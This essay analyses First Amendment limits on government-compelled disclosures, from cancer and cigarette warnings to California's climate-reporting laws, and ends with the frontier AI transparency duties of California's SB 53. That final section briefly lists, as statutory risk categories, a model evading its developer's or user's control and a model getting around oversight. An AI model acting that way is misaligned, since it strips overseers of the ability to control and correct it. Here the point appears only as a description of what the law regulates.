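The political meaning comes from *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). The case concerned crisis pregnancy centers, which offer pregnant women tests and counseling and generally oppose abortion. A California law required licensed centers to post a notice that the state had programs providing "immediate free or low-cost access" to contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and to include a telephone number. Unlicensed centers had to announce that they were not licensed as medical facilities and that no licensed provider supervised their services.

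The Supreme Court held 5–4 that both notices were probably unconstitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Zauderer* did not cover the licensed centers' notice because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because it concerned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He also found that the notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because the law left out most of the clinics that served poor women and California could have advertised its programs itself.

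Every word of that notice was true, so a statement can be controversial even when no one disputes its accuracy. How much a political topic matters by itself is less clear, because the centers also had to advertise someone else's services. The unlicensed centers' notice described the centers themselves, and Thomas did not call it controversial. He did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, but he found the notice unduly burdensome. California had offered only a hypothetical justification, and a center with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages.

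Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that *NIFLA* gave companies a new argument against disclosures unrelated to abortion. The Ninth Circuit did not accept it at first. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the wireless industry's trade association challenged a notice that Berkeley, California, required phone shops to give customers. The notice said that phones must meet federal guidelines on radio-frequency radiation "to assure safety", and that a customer who carried a connected phone in a pocket or bra "may exceed the federal guidelines". It also referred customers to the manual.

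The court applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the notice. It checked each sentence, found all of them accurate and none inflammatory, and reasoned that the notice did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. People did disagree about whether phone radiation was dangerous, but the court did not think that disagreement made the notice controversial. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, thought her colleagues had missed "the forest for the trees". Taken together, the sentences told customers that carrying a phone was unsafe, which she considered untrue. (Berkeley later lost on a different ground, when a trial judge held in 2020 that federal radio regulation overrode the ordinance.)

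### Cancer warnings and the message as a whole

Friedland's approach prevailed in two disputes over California's Proposition 65. This 1986 ballot measure requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". The state can list a chemical because it causes cancer in animals, even if nobody has shown that it does so in people.

Acrylamide forms when potatoes, grain and coffee are fried, roasted or baked. The California Chamber of Commerce sued in 2019 over the standard warning, which described acrylamide as "known to the State of California to cause cancer". A trial judge blocked the warning in 2021, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in 2022. The appeals court found "known" misleading because it had a complex legal meaning that shoppers would not guess, according to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds block on acrylamide warning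 for food products*. For a similar reason, a statutory definition had not been enough to justify requiring the phrase "conflict free".

California tried softer wording. One version called acrylamide "a probable human carcinogen" and said that many factors affect a person's risk. The latest let a business cite one official body's finding, for example by stating that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, "has found that acrylamide is probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC had made that finding, but in May 2025 Judge Daniel Calabretta, of the federal trial court for eastern California, ruled against all the versions and permanently barred the state from requiring a Proposition 65 warning for acrylamide in food.

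Calabretta relied on the Ninth Circuit's 2023 decision about a warning for glyphosate, the main ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. The warning reported IARC's view that glyphosate was probably carcinogenic and the US Environmental Protection Agency's view that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", and added that other authorities agreed with the agency. Even though each sentence was literally true, the court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the warning as a whole conveyed that glyphosate was unsafe, a claim that was "at best, disputed".

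Official bodies agreed more about acrylamide. IARC, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Toxicology Program had all classified it as a probable or likely human carcinogen. But they had assessed whether acrylamide can cause cancer at some dose (a hazard), not how likely it is to do so at the doses people eat (a risk). Their findings rested mainly on studies of rats and mice given large amounts. The Chamber's epidemiologist had reviewed 62 studies of people and found no consistent link to cancer. California's experts replied that such studies are bad at detecting a link because cancer takes decades to develop and people change their diets. They also said that some newer studies did connect acrylamide with ovarian, breast and endometrial cancer.

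Calabretta found that shoppers would take the warning to mean that the food raised their own risk of cancer, and that scientists had not settled whether it did. He did not decide that question himself. California had argued both that the warning merely repeated official findings and that it protected people's health. Calabretta replied that the state "cannot have it both ways", because the warning could protect people only by telling them that the food was risky.

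This is a serious problem for any state that hopes to avoid a scientific dispute by quoting an agency. The quotation does little for safety unless it worries readers, and if it worries them, it conveys the disputed message. Calabretta distinguished Berkeley's notice because it mentioned no particular illness and only compared a phone's radiation with a federal guideline. That distinction is weak, because a customer told that a habit may exceed guidelines meant to "assure safety" will probably conclude that the habit is unsafe. If the Ninth Circuit judged Berkeley's notice today by its overall message, the city might well lose.

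Both cancer warnings then failed intermediate scrutiny, mostly because of the same scientific dispute that had made them "controversial" and ruled out the more lenient test. A misleading warning does not advance the state's interest in health, and California could instead publish its views on its own website or pay for advertisements.

### Why the cigarette warnings survived

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached the opposite result in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had ordered cigarette makers to print one of eleven warnings on the top half of the front and back of each pack and on a fifth of each advertisement. One read "WARNING: Smoking causes head and neck cancer" beside a picture of a woman with a large tumor on her neck. The trial judge had refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because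 people could interpret such pictures in different ways.

The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that a picture can be factual, and that a true statement does not stop being factual because it frightens or disgusts people. It treated a factual statement as controversial only if its truth is unsettled or disproved, or if its subject is a live political dispute. Neither was the case for the smoking warnings, so the court applied *Zauderer* and found them reasonably related to the government's interest in helping the public understand the harms of smoking. It also thought the warnings left the companies enough room for their own messages.

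The D.C. Circuit had struck down an earlier set of picture warnings in 2012 because it saw them as attempts to provoke emotion rather than inform. It had also limited *Zauderer* to disclosures meant to prevent deception, a view that the full court abandoned in the meat-label case. The new warnings did not go onto packs after the 2024 decision. In January 2025 the trial judge blocked the FDA's rule again, this time because the agency had departed from the list of warnings that Congress wrote.

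The Fifth and Ninth Circuits differ less over the law than these results suggest. Both treat an unsettled claim about health as controversial. Scientists agree that smoking causes cancer in people at the doses smokers inhale, but they had not agreed that french fries do. The circuits conflict more clearly over the size of a warning. In 2019 the full Ninth Circuit rejected a San Francisco health warning that would have filled a fifth of each advertisement for sugary drinks, because the city had not justified making it so large.

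Under the cigarette case, a statement is also not controversial merely because the seller dislikes it or because it reflects badly on the product. The Ninth Circuit faulted the glyphosate warning for making companies convey a message "fundamentally at odds" with their businesses, but a cigarette maker that has to print a picture of a tumor could make the same complaint more strongly. "Smoking causes cancer" is as damaging as "not conflict free", but it describes what the product does and leaves the reader to judge the manufacturer. None of these later warning decisions depended on moral accusation alone.

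### A flask on the label and a warning on the screen

A 2026 case from New Mexico shows that a disclosure can fail even if it only names an ingredient. PFAS are a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, often called "forever chemicals". The state planned to require most products with intentionally added PFAS to carry a drawing of a laboratory flask with the word "PFAS" inside, starting with products made after 1 January 2027. Complex durable goods could carry the symbol in their manuals and specification sheets instead.

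A coalition of trade groups sued, and Judge Margaret Strickland granted a preliminary injunction on 16 September 2026 (News From The States, *Federal judge sides with manufacturers, blocks New Mexico's PFAS labeling rule*, 2026). She found no "reasonable fit" between the label and the state's interest in health and the environment, according to Carra and Morrow's *Federal Court Enjoins Sweeping New Mexico PFAS Labeling Obligations* (2026). That phrase comes from the intermediate scrutiny test. A company's separate challenge was pending in state court. The state could appeal to the Tenth Circuit, but Carra and Morrow thought the label was unlikely to take effect on time.

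Whether a manufacturer added PFAS to a product is a plain fact, so the label's weakness seems to be in what it would achieve. Shoppers could not learn from the symbol how much PFAS a product contains, which PFAS it contains, or whether any of it reaches the user. New Mexico separately requires manufacturers to report to the state the amount and purpose of each PFAS. Carra and Morrow note that neither lawsuit affects that duty.

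The dispute over social media is closer to the cancer cases. California's Assembly Bill 56 will require platforms to display a warning that, according to the US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public-health spokesperson, social media is associated with significant mental-health harms and has not been proven safe for young users. NetChoice, a technology trade group, asked a federal court in October 2026 to strike the law down (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*; Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). No ruling had been reported by mid-November.

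Similar laws elsewhere also face legal challenges. Minnesota's was on hold in July while litigation continued (Hoggard 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*). NetChoice also sued New York on 13 November, comparing the state's law with a Colorado measure that a court had already enjoined (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

California can argue that the Surgeon General did issue the warning, but the same defense failed for IARC's finding on acrylamide, in a decision that followed Ninth Circuit precedent. The words "has not been proven safe" may be easier to defend because they report a lack of evidence rather than a proven harm. But a judge who looks at the overall message would ask what a teenager is likely to conclude from them.

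### Whose opinion is a warning?

NetChoice's broader objection is that these laws make companies act as a "mouthpiece" for the government. Calvert's *The Right Not to Speak* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that states are making platforms convey "subjective government warnings" and express the state's viewpoints. On this view, a government that wants to persuade people should do so in its own name. In the Minnesota case, NetChoice called the effect of social media on mental health a "highly controversial topic" that scholars intensely debate, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026).

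Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, answered that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech", according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026). He meant that a platform could still say whatever it liked. That is a fair answer to a complaint about censorship, but the objection to compelled speech is that the company has to deliver the message at all.

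Justice Stephen Breyer gave a stronger reply in his *NIFLA* dissent. Almost every disclosure law requires someone to say a particular thing, he wrote, so the majority's reasoning threatened rules that nobody thinks of as censorship. His examples included laws requiring hospitals to tell new parents about child seat belts and laws requiring signs beside elevators to show where the stairs are. The government likewise wants people to read the warning on a bottle of bleach, and it could post that warning on its own website instead.

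Thomas answered that the Court was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Breyer doubted that this assurance would prevent much litigation. The phrase "long considered permissible" protects established warnings, but offers little support for warnings about a new hazard. Congress first required cigarette warnings in 1965, when the tobacco industry still disputed the science.

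The "mouthpiece" argument is therefore too broad if it means that a government may never write a warning for a company to print. Calvert's word "subjective" suggests a narrower version, in which the government may not make a company present a claim as settled when the evidence has not settled it. Courts have accepted that version, which still allows the warning label on bleach.

### When scientists disagree about a hazard

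The government can sometimes require a statement on a subject that scientists dispute, but the dispute matters when it concerns the conclusion an ordinary reader would draw from the statement. Calabretta wrote that the law does not demand complete consensus or a warning that sets out the whole debate. The Ninth Circuit has asked for a "strong scientific consensus", and the government has to show that it exists.

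That burden gives companies a reason to fund dissent. Calabretta noted that the toxicologist who testified for the Chamber in the acrylamide case had longstanding ties to industry-backed organizations. But the Chamber could also cite doubts from the FDA, the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society. A company that could cite only its own paid experts would have a much weaker case, though these decisions do not establish how much independent doubt is enough.

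When a hazard is disputed, it is legally safer for a legislature to require a measurement than a conclusion. "This serving contains 20 micrograms of acrylamide" is true whether or not acrylamide in food causes cancer. The New Mexico case suggests that the state would still need to explain what people can do with the number, and a judge might object if the law placed it under the word "WARNING". The state would need better evidence about the amounts people eat before requiring a statement that the food may cause cancer.

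This makes it hardest for the government to compel a warning when a hazard is new, even though people know least about the hazard then and may most want a warning. Until the evidence improves, the government can publish its own warning, pay for research or regulate the product directly. A required danger warning on an AI model would face the same difficulty, because experts disagree about how dangerous the models are.

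## When does a required company report stop being commercial speech?

Courts readily classify a warning label as commercial speech because it is attached to a product for sale. A company report is harder to classify. It may appear on a website or in a state archive, cover a whole business rather than one product, and be read mostly by people who will never buy anything from the company. If a judge decides that the report is not commercial speech, the state has to satisfy strict scrutiny, and it usually loses.

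Until fairly recently, courts usually treated factual disclosure requirements for businesses as commercial speech and reviewed them under *Zauderer*, as Sokhansanj and Arnold describe. A company could object that a required statement was controversial, but winning that point only moved the case to intermediate scrutiny, as happened with the cancer warnings. Since 2024, Ninth Circuit judges have also considered controversy when deciding whether the speech is commercial, so the same objection can now lead directly to strict scrutiny.

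Judges have no settled definition to apply at that stage. They usually look to *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about pamphlets that a condom maker mailed to the public. The pamphlets discussed sexual health, but the Court treated them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to products, and were mailed for an economic motive. These factors suit voluntary speech but fit compelled reports badly, because a company that publishes something only because it must rarely has a financial reason to publish it. If judges applied the factors literally, hardly any mandatory report would count as commercial speech.

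The Ninth Circuit has not gone that far. In 2025 it held that Oregon's required drug-price information was commercial speech, although drug makers sent it to a state agency rather than to buyers. At the January 2026 argument in the climate-disclosure case, the judges kept returning to how closely the disclosures were "tethered" to commercial transactions, according to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*. Two 2024 decisions had already shown that this connection can be too loose for a required report to count as commercial speech.

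### Reports on hate speech and on risks to children

California's Assembly Bill 587 required large social media companies to report to the state attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. The reports had to cover hate speech, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, according to *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A company had to explain how its terms of service defined and handled each topic, and provide statistics on the posts it had flagged.

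X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued over the law. A trial judge allowed it under *Zauderer*, but in September 2024 Ninth Circuit Judges Milan Smith, Mark Bennett and Anthony Johnstone reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. California had defended the reports as a transparency measure about a product. The judges asked, "transparency into what?" The reports would reveal, for example, whether a company regarded slogans from a campus protest as hate speech, or posts about election fraud as misinformation. Those are opinions on political questions, and the judges did not think a company turned them into commercial speech by writing them into its policies.

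The judges also objected to the format, writing that a company would have to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State" (quoted by AEI, the think tank that published Calvert's paper). By answering under the state's headings, a company would imply a view on whether and how it should moderate each kind of post. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting requirement would probably fail it. California could have learned much of what it wanted by milder means, such as having companies disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the reasons. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce these parts of the law.

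Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court suggested a law could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and their "existing content moderating policies". The difference can be small in practice. If a platform's policy defines hate speech, the public learns the same definition whether the company posts the policy or copies the definition into a state form. But a platform that has never used the word "radicalization" has no policy on it to post, and it would have to state on the form that it has no definition, which critics could use against it. A law that requires companies to publish documents they already have therefore looks safer than one that requires them to fill in a questionnaire.

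The other 2024 decision, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act required a business to write a report on the risks to children, including the risk that they would see harmful content, before offering a new online service they were likely to use. The business also had to plan how to reduce those risks, and had to give the report to the attorney general on request. NetChoice, which is now fighting the social media warnings, challenged the law.

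The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports. It held that they were not commercial speech because they made businesses "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would encounter harmful material. A business cannot assess that risk without deciding which lawful content is harmful, and the court thought the state was using companies as its censors. California could have encouraged voluntary content filters or taught parents to use them. (In March 2026 the court partly lifted a later injunction against the same law, because NetChoice had not shown that it would probably defeat a requirement to estimate users' ages, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026).)

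In the 2024 opinion, the judges accepted that the government might be able to make businesses measure and report some kinds of risk from their services. They objected because the risk in this case was exposure to speech the state disliked. On that reading, a report about physical or financial dangers might still be ordinary commercial speech, and the climate case tested that possibility.

### California's two climate laws

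Governor Gavin Newsom signed both climate laws in October 2023. Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Senate Bill 261 (SB 261) has a lower revenue threshold of $500 million and requires companies to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

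SB 253 divides emissions into three scopes. For a furniture maker, Scope 1 covers emissions from sources it owns or controls, such as its boiler and delivery trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the remaining emissions connected with the business, such as those from sawing the timber, making the steel for the screws, and disposing of old chairs. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026, and Scope 3 reports were to begin in 2027.

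The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024. In August 2025, Judge Otis Wright of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to block either law. He called the emissions disclosures "purely factual and uncontroversial" and thought the more narrative risk reports would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*. The business groups appealed and also asked the Supreme Court for emergency help. On 18 November 2025 the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 but not SB 253, without giving reasons, and the groups then withdrew their Supreme Court request.

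Judges Jacqueline Nguyen, Bennett, and Kiyo Matsumoto decided the climate-disclosure case a year later. Nguyen wrote the majority opinion. Bennett had also sat on the *X Corp.* panel, and Matsumoto was a visiting trial judge from Brooklyn.

### Emissions from a company's own operations

According to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, the Chamber argued that neither law was "closely tethered" to a product or transaction, because the disclosures covered "every product" and appeared outside any advertisement or offer. This objection is reasonable if commercial speech has to help shoppers, since they don't use a company-wide emissions total to decide whether to buy a particular product.

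Nguyen answered it by looking at a different transaction, in which the relevant customers are people deciding whether to invest in the company. *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), an account by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the opinion at length. Nguyen reasoned that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may be a sign that an investment will return less. The disclosures were also factual and concerned the company's own operations. They did not require anyone to "attribute culpability" or to endorse California's climate policy, so they avoided Judge Randolph's objection to "conflict free".

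This reasoning helps states because it treats a report about a whole company as commercial speech, even if the report never mentions a product. It also needs some limit, since almost any fact about a large company might interest an investor. For example, board members' political ideologies could affect a company's profits, but Randolph had thought it obvious that the government could not make companies disclose them. The majority partly limits the reasoning by emphasizing facts about a company's own operations, though a director's party membership is arguably a fact about the company too.

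The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny and left open, as the court had in the Oregon case, whether *Zauderer* governs. The next state to require a factual company report therefore can't be sure of getting *Zauderer*'s more lenient test. It should prepare evidence to meet intermediate scrutiny, and so should anyone defending California's AI training-data law, which the Ninth Circuit is also considering.

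California gave three reasons for requiring the emissions reports. The majority accepted two as substantial: giving investors accurate information that companies had and they lacked, and reducing emissions. It credited studies that found lower emissions under mandatory reporting. The third reason was preventing misleading speech. California said that some companies advertised themselves as environmentally responsible while misleading consumers but, as Morrison Foerster explains, the record did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled consumers. Some of the conduct the state complained about, such as lobbying against climate bills while using green branding, was not inherently misleading either.

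This finding makes the ruling more useful to other states, because a regulator does not have to prove that an industry has deceived people before requiring facts about the industry's own operations. The majority also rejected the Chamber's proposals for a narrower law. California did not have to limit the reports to publicly traded companies or to estimate the emissions itself.

### Other people's emissions

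The majority reached the opposite result on Scope 3, holding that reporting these emissions was not commercial speech because they had too weak a link to the company's own operations and to decisions about investing in it. The opinion describes Scope 3 as "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", which consists of a company's suppliers, distributors and customers. At the hearing, the Chamber had argued that SB 253 makes companies take responsibility for emissions that belong to the businesses they deal with, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261*.

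The state therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny. The judges assumed that its interests were compelling but found the requirement not narrowly tailored. Other businesses hold most of the data, so our furniture maker would have to ask every sawmill, steelworks and trucking firm for figures or use industry averages. The majority thought neither method would be accurate enough to justify the requirement when milder options existed, such as voluntary reporting or estimates by the state. It also thought the effect of Scope 3 emissions on a company's own financial risk was too remote to matter much to investors. California had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

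The treatment of state emissions estimates shows how much the choice of test matters. The majority rejected the Chamber's proposal to use them instead of Scope 1 and 2 company reports, but for Scope 3 it named them as an alternative the state should have considered. The facts explain some of the difference. A company knows how much gas its boiler burned better than any official does, but it may have to guess at another company's emissions, such as a sawmill's, and the state can guess too. The test also mattered, because intermediate scrutiny let the state choose company reports over a workable substitute, while under strict scrutiny such a substitute counted heavily against the state.

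The majority's view of investors is open to question. A brief supporting California in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* argued that the state had adopted longstanding accounting standards in response to demand from investors and consumers. An investor in an oil company may care a lot about emissions from the fuel its customers burn, because a carbon tax or a switch to electric cars would reduce sales. The majority's point seems stronger for a company like the furniture maker, whose Scope 3 total combines emissions from thousands of small, loosely related sources.

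### Predictions about climate risk

SB 261 was the more vulnerable law from the start. It required a company to report publicly on its "climate-related financial risk" and on the measures it had adopted to reduce or adapt to that risk. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261* contrasts SB 261 with a law that only requires companies to "report the metric". The reports followed headings from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international group drawn largely from business and finance. They covered how a company's leaders oversee climate risk, how the risk affects the company's strategy, how the company manages it, and which metrics and targets the company uses.

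California's lawyers argued that such disclosure was routine, since companies describe business risks all the time, and that a company can disclose a risk without endorsing a policy. The brief supporting California added that businesses had designed the Task Force's standards and already used them voluntarily. The Chamber answered that California had made a voluntary framework mandatory without aiming it at a specific harm such as deception, according to JD Supra's *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*.

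All three judges would have blocked SB 261. The majority thought a company could not write the report without predicting future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and saying how climate change should influence its business model and planning. Nguyen described these as "subjective ideological assessments" and said that the law makes companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". The reports were therefore not commercial speech, and strict scrutiny applied. California could instead have offered incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

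Many companies already write such reports, but that does little to help the state, because people freely say many things that the government could not order them to say. California's better argument is that a statement like "a carbon tax would raise our fuel costs" takes no side on whether the tax is a good idea. But the majority read SB 261 as requiring more than such statements, because a company also had to explain what it was doing about the risk. A company that planned to do nothing would have to say so in a report whose format presents climate change as something to manage.

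The suggestion that California could regulate emissions directly follows from strict scrutiny, under which the only burden courts count is the burden on speech. Companies would probably find emission limits far more expensive than writing a report, but having to install a new boiler, for example, doesn't burden a factory owner's speech.

The SB 261 ruling also means states can rely less on the qualification in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, where the court in 2024 left room for risk reports that did not involve judging other people's speech. SB 261's reports concerned floods, fuel prices and lawsuits, and they still fell outside commercial speech. The majority relied on the combination of prediction, value judgment and a politically divisive subject, and did not hold that every risk report falls outside the category. But a legislature can no longer assume that a risk report is commercial speech just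 because the risk is financial or physical.

### The partial dissent and the next steps

Stempel reports that Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws, so he disagreed with his colleagues on Scope 1 and 2. WilmerHale lists him as otherwise concurring only in the judgment, which normally means a judge accepts the result without adopting all the reasoning. Only two judges, one of them visiting, therefore supported the ruling on Scope 1 and 2, and a larger group of the court's judges could overturn it.

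A request for such a rehearing was generally due within 14 days of the judgment, or by around 23 November 2026 according to WilmerHale. Neither the Dispute Index, which updated its page that day, nor Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* listed a request. Either side could also ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Chamber said it would seek permanent injunctions in the trial court. ExxonMobil has its own lawsuit against both laws, filed in October 2025 in a different California trial court, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). In that case, ExxonMobil also argues that federal securities law overrides SB 261.

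Judge Wright has to decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. California courts consider whether the invalid part can be removed cleanly from the text, whether the remainder works by itself, and whether the legislature would have passed the remainder alone. The state seems to have a strong argument on the second test, since companies can report their own emissions without knowing their suppliers', and the timetable had them report only their own in 2026. The Chamber has more room to argue that legislators would not have passed the rest alone, because Scope 3 is by far the largest of the three totals for many companies. If Wright finds that the parts cannot be separated, he will probably block the Scope 1 and 2 duties too while the case continues.

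The Ninth Circuit sent severability questions back to the trial courts in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*. If a legislature puts a constitutionally risky reporting duty in the same statute as safer ones, the government may spend years defending the safer ones too. The legislature can reduce that risk by drafting each duty to work on its own and stating that the duties are severable.

### Three distinctions, and where each is weak

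The climate-disclosure ruling distinguishes reports that California can probably require from those it probably cannot by whose conduct they describe, whether they cover the past or the future, and whether they contain measurements or judgments. The two decisions from 2024 fit these distinctions.

| Required report | Whose conduct | Past or future | Measurement or judgment | Commercial speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
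| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | The company's own, in the majority's view | Past | Measurement | Yes |
| Scope 3 emissions | Suppliers, customers and others | Past | Measurement, often by estimate | No |
| Climate-related financial risk | The company's own exposure and plans | Mostly future | Judgment | No |
| Hate speech and misinformation (*X Corp.*) | The company's own moderation of users' posts | Past and present | Judgment | No |
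| Risks to children (*NetChoice*) | The company's service and other people's content | Future | Judgment | No |

Only the Scope 1 and 2 reports are on the safer side of all three contrasts. Scope 3 suggests that describing other people's conduct can be enough to defeat a report, even if it contains only figures about past events. *X Corp.* suggests that a judgment on a political subject can also be enough, even when it concerns the past. The two forward-looking reports also require judgments, so none of the five isolates the effect of prediction. The cases do not settle how a court would treat a plain forecast, such as the amount of fuel a company expects to burn next year.

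Scope 2 already blurs the distinction between a company's own conduct and the conduct of others, because the emissions come from a power plant that the company usually does not own. The Chamber attacked Scope 2 together with Scope 3 for that reason. The majority could reply that a company decides how much electricity to use, but it also decides how much steel to buy, and emissions from making the steel fall under Scope 3. The more convincing difference is practical, since a company has a meter and a few energy suppliers but may have thousands of other suppliers.

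A company can also move emissions between categories. If the furniture maker sells its trucks and hires a delivery firm, the exhaust from the same journeys moves from Scope 1 to Scope 3, and California probably loses the power to make the company report it. Courts have long accepted some labels that describe other people's conduct, such as "Born in Canada" on meat, which describes what the rancher did rather than the meat packer. That label is closely tied to a product on sale, which suggests that third-party conduct matters mainly when the report has no such tie. For AI, the equivalent distinction would be between a developer's own tests of a model and a report on what thousands of customers do with it.

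Predictions are common in commercial disclosures. Lenders tell borrowers what their monthly payments will be, drug labels warn of possible side effects, and US securities rules make public companies describe the main risks to their business. If every required prediction fell outside commercial speech, all of these would face strict scrutiny, and it is hard to believe that the Ninth Circuit meant that. A court could distinguish the loan payments because they are calculated from the contract, and the side effects because they come from clinical trials. Annual reports to investors are harder to distinguish. A company that tells shareholders new regulation may hurt profits is making much the same prediction that the majority found objectionable in SB 261. A court defending the securities rules would probably point to their long history and their connection to the sale of shares.

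Statements about plans are also hard to classify. "We will close the plant in 2030" is a forecast, but "our board has adopted a plan to close the plant in 2030" is a fact about what the board has done. A legislature can often avoid requiring a forecast by asking what a company has decided instead of what it expects. *X Corp.* limits this technique. The judges there refused to treat a company's political opinions as commercial speech merely because the company had recorded them in a policy.

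**Measurement or judgment.** Two honest accountants can produce different totals for the same company, even for Scope 1 emissions, because the totals depend on choices of method. A company that owns 40 percent of a factory may count 40 percent of its emissions under one accepted method, and all or none of them under another, depending on whether it controls the factory. To add methane to carbon dioxide, an accountant has to choose a period for comparing their warming effects, and a shorter period makes methane count for more.

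Companies still agree on how to make most of these choices because they follow a common standard, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. That may be why the result feels like a measurement. But the standard does not explain why Scope 3 failed, since SB 253 requires companies to measure Scope 3 "in conformance with" the same protocol, as the Central District of California's *Order Chamber v. Randolph* notes. A shared method can make two companies' figures comparable even when the underlying data are poor, and the majority objected to the data.

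Companies also make judgments that nobody regards as ideological, such as estimating in their accounts how many customers will never pay their bills. SB 261 reports involve similar decisions about assumptions, time horizons and which risks are large enough to mention. But readers will take the results as a position on climate policy, so the difference is partly political. A required judgment on an uncontroversial subject might still count as commercial speech, but a legislature cannot be sure the subject will still be uncontroversial when a court hears the case.

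## What must frontier developers disclose today?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes frontier developers publish safety information, but as of early December 2026 only California's is in force. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and parts of Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) start on 1 January 2027, and Illinois gives developers until 2028 to comply with the rest.

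SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then set up a working group on frontier models, and SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law. Staff of a California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information.

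### Which companies, and which risks

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count includes any later training that modifies the model. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model and intends to use that many operations to train it.

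Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law firm Akerman estimates that the same thresholds in Illinois's law cover perhaps a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The duties mainly concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

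- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out many harms that people associate with AI, such as biased hiring decisions, election misinformation and lost jobs. A cyberattack that human hackers closely direct does not meet the second condition, however much damage it does. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

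### What developers publish

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on its website, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- building national, international and industry standards into the framework
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying protections in response to those assessments
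- reviewing the assessments and protections before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess the risks and protections
- updating the framework
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces and that make a model work) from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out these procedures
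- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The law specifies the topics but largely leaves the content to the company. For example, a developer chooses its own thresholds. It must also describe its approach to outside assessments, but *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that this is a commitment in the company's own words and does not require an audit.

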